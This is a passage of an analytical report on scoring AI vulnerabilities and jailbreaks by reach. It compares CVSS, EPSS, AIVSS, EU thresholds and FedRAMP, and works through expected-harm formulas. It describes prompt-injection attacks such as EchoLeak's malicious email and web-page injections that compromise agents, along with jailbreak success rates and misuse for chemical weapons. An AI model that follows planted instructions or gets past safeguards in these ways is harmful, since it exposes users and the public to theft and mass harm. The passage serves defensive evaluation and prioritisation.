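OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, addresses risks that older systems weren't designed for. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) presented the latest draft in March. OWASP describes an agent as a "force multiplier" and includes "risk amplification factors" in its scoring. Its ten core risks include failures that cascade from one agent to others and attacks through the supply chain, both of which can spread a single flaw to many systems. But listing these risks doesn't measure how many organisations use a particular agent. EchoLeak's public record has no AIVSS score.

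The table compares the systems that do provide a result, or the basis for one.

| System | Result for EchoLeak | Main facts used | Organisations exposed | Microsoft's central fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.3 or 7.5 | Ease of attack and type of damage | Not used | Small optional reduction, as for any official fix |
| CISA's SSVC assessment | Automatable, total impact, no exploitation | Automation, control gained, evidence of attacks | Not used | Not used |
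| CISA's 2026 deadlines | 3 or 60 days | The same facts, plus public exposure | Not used | Not used, though nothing is left to repair |
| EPSS | 7.2% | Predicted exploitation | At most indirectly | Little visible effect after 18 months |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | No known exploitation to list | Evidence of attacks | Not used | Not used |

Counting customers wouldn't settle the disagreements about EchoLeak, which concern its severity and exposure. The scores of 9.3 and 7.5 differ because they reflect different views of what one successful attack can do. Likewise, if CISA had judged the attacker's control to be partial, the deadline would have been 14 days instead of three.

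### Laws that use reach to choose whom to regulate

Two European Union laws use the number of users to decide which companies have extra duties. One is the AI Act, described here as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", for instance from a model to companies that build products on it and then to their customers.

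The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is a rough proxy for capability and doesn't depend on how many people use the model. But the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and reach is one of its criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no fixed threshold. Developers of models in this category must test them against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

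The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets a much higher threshold for online platforms and search engines, reserving its strictest duties for designated services with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, since one counts businesses and the other counts mostly individuals. If 10,000 businesses each used a model to serve 4,500 different people, the model would also reach 45 million people.

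Both thresholds apply to a whole model or service, so they can't rank the flaws within it. A designated company's legal status is the same whether a flaw affects every user or only a dozen. The thresholds can also miss widely used components. A free software package may have no registered business users even though thousands of other programs depend on it.

Reach can still matter once a company falls under the rules. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year, considering how severe and how likely they are. Its preamble suggests asking whether a harm could affect many people and how hard it would be to reverse. This guidance concerns broad risks from the service and doesn't rank security flaws.

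### A US rule that ranks individual flaws by reach

FedRAMP uses reach to rank individual flaws, but only roughly. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires cloud providers to rate each flaw by its likely effect on the government agencies that use the service. The lowest rating, N0, means harm is extremely unlikely. The highest, N5, means a debilitating effect on more than one agency, according to Lunato and Hughes, who describe the rules on the website of the cloud company Knox Systems. In an earlier draft, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, a catastrophic effect on a single agency rated N4. A flaw can therefore move up a level because it affects a second agency, even if the harm to each agency stays the same.

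If several agencies used Copilot and the theft of their files counted as debilitating, a flaw like EchoLeak would rate N5. It would get the same rating whether it affected two agencies or 200. The provider assigns the rating and is well placed to judge reach because it knows who its customers are.

The FedRAMP rules also take into account that a provider can protect all its customers at once. Lunato and Hughes explain that providers have to check whether anything sent from the internet could reach the flaw, even indirectly. EchoLeak's malicious email would clearly meet this test. If the provider blocks that route for everyone, FedRAMP may not require a full repair. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

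## Should safety evaluations weight vulnerabilities by reach?

FedRAMP's ratings reflect reach only roughly. A finer method would estimate how much harm each flaw is likely to do in total and rank flaws by the result:

expected harm = chance of exploitation × reach × share compromised × harm per victim

Suppose a security team learns of two flaws on the same day. The payments flaw is in an AI agent that approves large transfers at ten companies. An attack would succeed against half of them and cost each victim $1 million. The shopping flaw is in an assistant with a million users. An attack would succeed against 5% of them and cost each victim $200. If there is a 50% chance that somebody exploits each flaw, the expected harm is

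payments flaw: 50% × 10 × 50% × $1 million = $2.5 million

shopping flaw: 50% × 1 million × 5% × $200 = $5 million

A ranking by severity alone puts the payments flaw first, because each of its victims loses 5,000 times as much. A team with time for only one repair would then leave the flaw with the larger expected loss unfixed.

This order is sensitive to the estimates, though. If the attack on the shopping assistant compromises only 1% of users, its expected harm falls to $1 million and the payments flaw ranks first. The two flaws have equal expected harm at 2.5%. Assuming equal chances of exploitation is also a simplification. Attackers may be more likely to use the shopping flaw if one message works on every shopper while each company takes weeks of research. If the chances are 80% for the shopping flaw and 20% for the payments flaw, the shopping flaw ranks first even if it compromises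 only 1% of users, because its expected harm is $1.6 million and that of the payments flaw is $1 million.

Which flaw to repair first also depends on how much work each repair needs. If the payments flaw takes one day to fix and the shopping flaw takes ten, a day's work prevents $2.5 million of expected harm on the payments flaw and $500,000 on the shopping flaw. The team should then start with the payments flaw, although its total expected harm is smaller.

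### Who has argued for counting reach

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this formula for AI safety tests, but several people have argued for parts of it. Herley suggests ranking attacks by "probable harm to the population." He starts from the traditional advice that a secure system must block every possible attack, which leaves defenders no way to choose between precautions. The advice assumes that each user faces a determined attacker. But with two billion people online, even two million attackers would be outnumbered 1,000 to one, so most users can't each have their own attacker. Defenders therefore have to neglect some attacks, but he thinks they shouldn't neglect the scalable ones.

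Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), comes closest to explicitly calling for AI safety scores to include reach. Its *Beyond CVSS* argues that the severity of a safety finding should depend on the category of harm, the affected audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. On this view, a crude jailbreak with a harmful result can deserve a higher score than an elegant one whose output the customer doesn't care about.

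0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores jailbreaks partly by the companies and models affected. It adds its terms together, so wide coverage can make up for poor answers. A jailbreak that worked on every model and subject, with answers of 10% quality, would score 7.3 out of 10. The expected-harm formula multiplies its factors, so any factor close to zero brings the product close to zero. 0DIN limits the problem in JEF by requiring a minimum score on its content tests before it accepts a submission.

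Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, object to ranking jailbreaks by severity alone because it ignores whether the user can carry out what the model describes. They multiply severity by the chance that the user can do so, given the money, skill and equipment it takes. Their formula has no separate term for reach, but their severity scale gives higher scores to harms of broader scope, so multiplying their scores by the number of victims would count part of the reach twice.

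### When one user can kill many people

A count of compromised systems would badly understate the danger of some jailbreaks. Someone who gets help with a chemical weapon from a jailbroken model compromises no computer system except, loosely, the model itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. The help that jailbroken models give may also be good. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and measured the jailbroken models' performance on five benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at full length.

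The formula can deal with this if evaluators count the people harmed instead of the systems compromised. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Theirs rests on an estimate that amounts to

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

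The estimate covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such people there are, how long they would persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, with and without the AI model. Hired attackers then measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer adds that time to each attempt and assumes that some novices give up before they succeed. The harm due to the model is the difference between the total harm estimated with and without it.

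Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and a jailbroken model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model then adds

20 × 0.4% × 1,000 = 80 expected deaths per year

A count of compromised computers would include none of these deaths. The average of 80 is a little misleading, because the model would cause no deaths in most years and 1,000 in about one year in 12. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a set of jailbreak tests for models that process images, notes that aggregate safety figures often hide rare events with a very large impact. A government may reasonably pay more to prevent one disaster than to prevent the same number of deaths in separate accidents. A calculation of expected harm leaves out that preference unless someone adds it.

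### Dissidents and journalists

Ranking attacks by the number of people affected also gives low priority to those aimed at a few carefully chosen people. Herley, for example, places email and social-media accounts among the less valuable targets because thieves struggle to make money from them. He cites the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Herley thinks they would have found it hard to make money from this access. But a government looking for a journalist's sources would want the messages themselves. Herley analyses only attackers seeking money and leaves open who is most at risk from others.

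In principle, the formula also covers these victims, because harm per victim can include prison or death, but someone has to put a value on that harm. If the shopping flaw is exploited, its victims lose $10 million in total. An attack that compromises five of ten journalists would match that total only if evaluators valued the harm to each of the five at $2 million. At $1 million, the shopping flaw would rank first. A dispute about how much to protect a persecuted person would then look like a technical disagreement over an input.

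A better answer is to report expected harm separately for groups that face unusual danger, and to reserve some of the repair budget for them. Two papers support the separate reporting, though they study other kinds of harm and don't deal with hackers. *SHARP* (2026), which concerns social harms such as bias, criticises evaluations that average a model's behaviour, since two models with similar averages can distribute harm very differently. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models' safety for users with different levels of vulnerability and concluded that evaluating individual welfare requires methods other than the usual frameworks for universal risks.

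Even separate reporting depends on someone knowing about the attacks. Herley would give priority to attacks with clear evidence of success. That makes sense for mass fraud, which generates many complaints, but a spy who reads one dissident's email may leave no evidence.

### Reach that changes after release

Before a model's release, nobody knows how many people will use it or what they will connect it to. A flaw in a minor feature may become serious a year later if a popular product comes to depend on that feature.

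Leaving reach out of the score, however, assumes that every flaw has the same reach. A developer can instead calculate the point at which a decision would change. With a 5% share compromised, the shopping flaw overtakes the payments flaw at 500,000 users. If the assistant is about to launch with 10,000 users, the team can deal with the payments flaw first and reassess well before reaching that threshold.

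Clymer and colleagues propose something similar for jailbreaks. They point out that far more people can search for jailbreaks after a release than before it, and that people with no harmful aims may find one and share it. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing the safeguards and watching for jailbreaks online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a jailbreak suddenly defeated all safeguards, so the developer had enough time to respond.

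The delay comes from assuming that a novice needs weeks or months to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days, and leave that problem unsolved. A month would be far too slow for scalable attacks on agents, since the malicious Nx packages did their damage in about four hours. Evaluators have to estimate the reach of such attacks beforehand.

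### Attackers adapt to the ranking

Attackers can switch to flaws that defenders neglect. If developers repair only the flaws that expose millions of people, attackers have more reason to use the ones that expose thousands.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that neglected areas attract attacks, although the neglect they found was in the models' own refusals. They used a language model to label harmful requests by severity and by how much it would cost to carry them out. Among requests of moderate severity, an open-weight OpenAI model gave harmful answers to about 34% of the cheapest and none of the most expensive. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were mostly cheap to carry out, so the model was most resistant to the kinds of requests people seldom made. The researchers then designed attacks to exploit this weakness, which raised the success rate of one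 existing jailbreak method on a small Llama model from 48% to 68%.

Every ranking creates this incentive, including a ranking by severity, so the incentive isn't a reason to prefer a ranking that ignores reach. Defenders can even gain if the attackers' next choice costs more. For example, an attacker with about $10,000 who pays $10 per victim gets 1,000 victims. If a repair forces him into targeted attacks at $1,010 per victim, he gets about ten.

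The gain from weighting vulnerabilities by reach disappears if the neglected flaws are easy to exploit in bulk, and AI may make them so. Evaluators therefore have to group small flaws that one attacker could exploit together, and re-estimate how likely exploitation is after each important repair. If nobody updates the list of priorities, attackers will soon be able to use it to find neglected flaws.

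### Multiplying rough estimates

A product of four guesses can look far more exact than any of them. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, and all four errors were in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so the product would usually be within a factor of about nine. Two such estimates would have to differ about twentyfold to show with confidence which flaw was worse, so the twofold difference between $2.5 million and $5 million in the example is too small.

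Cautious assumptions don't solve this, because an evaluator who takes the pessimistic end of all four ranges reports 81 times the central estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think such a model is generally more useful than none.

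Even a rough estimate of reach seems useful, because reach varies so much. One flaw may expose ten companies and another a million people, and a threefold error barely affects that comparison. Evaluators can avoid false precision by reporting only the order of magnitude of expected harm. A payments flaw and a shopping flaw that both fall between $1 million and $10 million would then count as a tie, which the team could settle by the cost of repair. A flaw with an expected harm of $500 million would still stand out.

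### Four ways to design a score

The table applies four designs to the two flaws, with a 5% share compromised for the shopping flaw.

| Design | Which flaw comes first | Closest existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | Payments | Most current safety tests, according to Chen and colleagues | Ignores how many people are exposed |
| One expected-harm score | Shopping, narrowly | Clymer and colleagues' safety case | Hides value judgements and weak estimates |
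| Separate scores for severity and reach | Left to the reader | CNAS's separate axes for jailbreaks | Gives no order when the scores conflict |
| Severity threshold above which reach is ignored | Payments, if $1 million is above the threshold | Developers' capability thresholds, in part | Small differences near the threshold matter too much |

Weighting vulnerabilities by severity alone is easiest to apply before release, and it suits flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It can also leave a model unevenly protected. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more, in each of the other four domains, including cyberattacks, where misuse scales most easily. The comparison doesn't show why the developer's safeguards improved in only one domain, but a company that ranked risks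 by their worst outcome could easily get this result.

A single expected-harm score lets a team compare very different flaws and see which input matters most, but two different problems can have the same score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, addresses this by reporting three figures: how harmful a model's answers are when it complies, how often it doesn't comply, and the expected harm, which counts every refusal or empty answer as zero. A model that complies half the time with answers of severity 2 has the same expected harm as one that complies a tenth of the time with answers of severity 10. Better refusals would help the first model most, but the second may be more urgent because its rare failures are much worse.

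Average results can hide large differences between models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with ordinary harmful requests and then with the same requests inside known jailbreaks. They treat ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, and measure resistance by how much the share of safe answers falls under attack. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. But the increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, and three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those three may have been robust, or they may have recognised the form of a jailbreak without understanding the request.

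The CNAS proposal also keeps its axes separate, although none of them measures the number of victims. Separate scores let each reader apply their own priorities. A bank can look at severity, while the maintainer of a shared component looks at reach. But separate scores don't settle which flaw to prioritize in the hardest case, when one is more severe and another reaches more people.

A severity threshold settles that conflict in advance for the worst cases. Developers already do something comparable for whole models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the forum's member companies set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if it could otherwise enable serious harm. That description doesn't include the number of users as a factor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer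 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Quantitative thresholds would be harder to change unnoticed, but the recommendation doesn't mention reach either.

The threshold would make more sense if it measured the harm a single misuse could do to everyone affected, rather than the harm to each victim. With a threshold of $500,000 per victim, the payments flaw always ranks above the shopping flaw, even if it exposes only one company. The chemical weapon would exceed a threshold based on total harm per misuse, while the payments and shopping flaws would be ranked by expected harm.

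The most defensible scheme therefore combines three of the designs. Flaws that could plausibly contribute to mass casualties take priority regardless of reach. For the rest, evaluators publish severity and reach separately, and the people planning repairs rank flaws by expected harm, estimated to the nearest order of magnitude, when the two conflict. The scheme still needs separate protection for groups such as dissidents, because harm to them may fall below the mass-casualty threshold and they may be too few to raise total expected harm much.

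Industry proposals are not clearly moving toward weighting vulnerabilities by reach. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, none of which is explicitly a number of victims. Anthropic's draft scale also has no axis for victims.

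### What evaluators and deployers each know

An evaluator can measure several things before release that affect how far an attack could spread. One is how well the attack transfers, which the evaluator can test by running it on other models and tasks. Another is how much money or how many hours of skilled work it takes to find the attack. A third is how often the attack works, since one that succeeds once in 50 attempts is much less useful against many targets than one that succeeds every time. Gray Swan already publishes, for 54 models, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt in chemistry and biology succeeds.

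Current tests often leave out the settings where reach matters most. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues covers single text prompts and excludes tool-using agents and data poisoning, so its results can't show how many agents would follow instructions planted on one web page, or how many users would be exposed to a backdoor.

Only the deployer, the company that puts a model into a product, knows how many people use the product, which files and accounts an agent can open, and which outside components it has installed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. These duties roughly match what each party knows, though OpenAI doesn't propose weighting flaws by reach.

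The two sides could combine what they know without either disclosing everything. An evaluator might report that a prompt injection compromises 47 of every 1,000 agents that read it, which was the rate for Gray Swan's strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a deployer runs 200,000 such agents and 10% of them read the page that contains the injection. It can expect

200,000 × 10% × 4.7% = 940 compromised agents

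If half of those agents have permission to spend money, 470 of their owners could lose some. The evaluator couldn't have known either of the percentages the deployer supplied, and the deployer would have needed its own team of attackers to find the 4.7%. A company that keeps its user numbers secret could round the result to the nearest power of ten.

Measuring the reach of a vulnerability in a shared component requires someone to add up the users across companies. If 50 companies each have 20,000 users who depend on the same package, each company sees a modest problem, but a million people are exposed. The package's maintainers may not know who has installed it. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreak reports could collect such totals, although they propose it for other purposes. For open-weight models, even a clearinghouse would have to guess, because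 anyone can run a downloaded copy without telling the developer.
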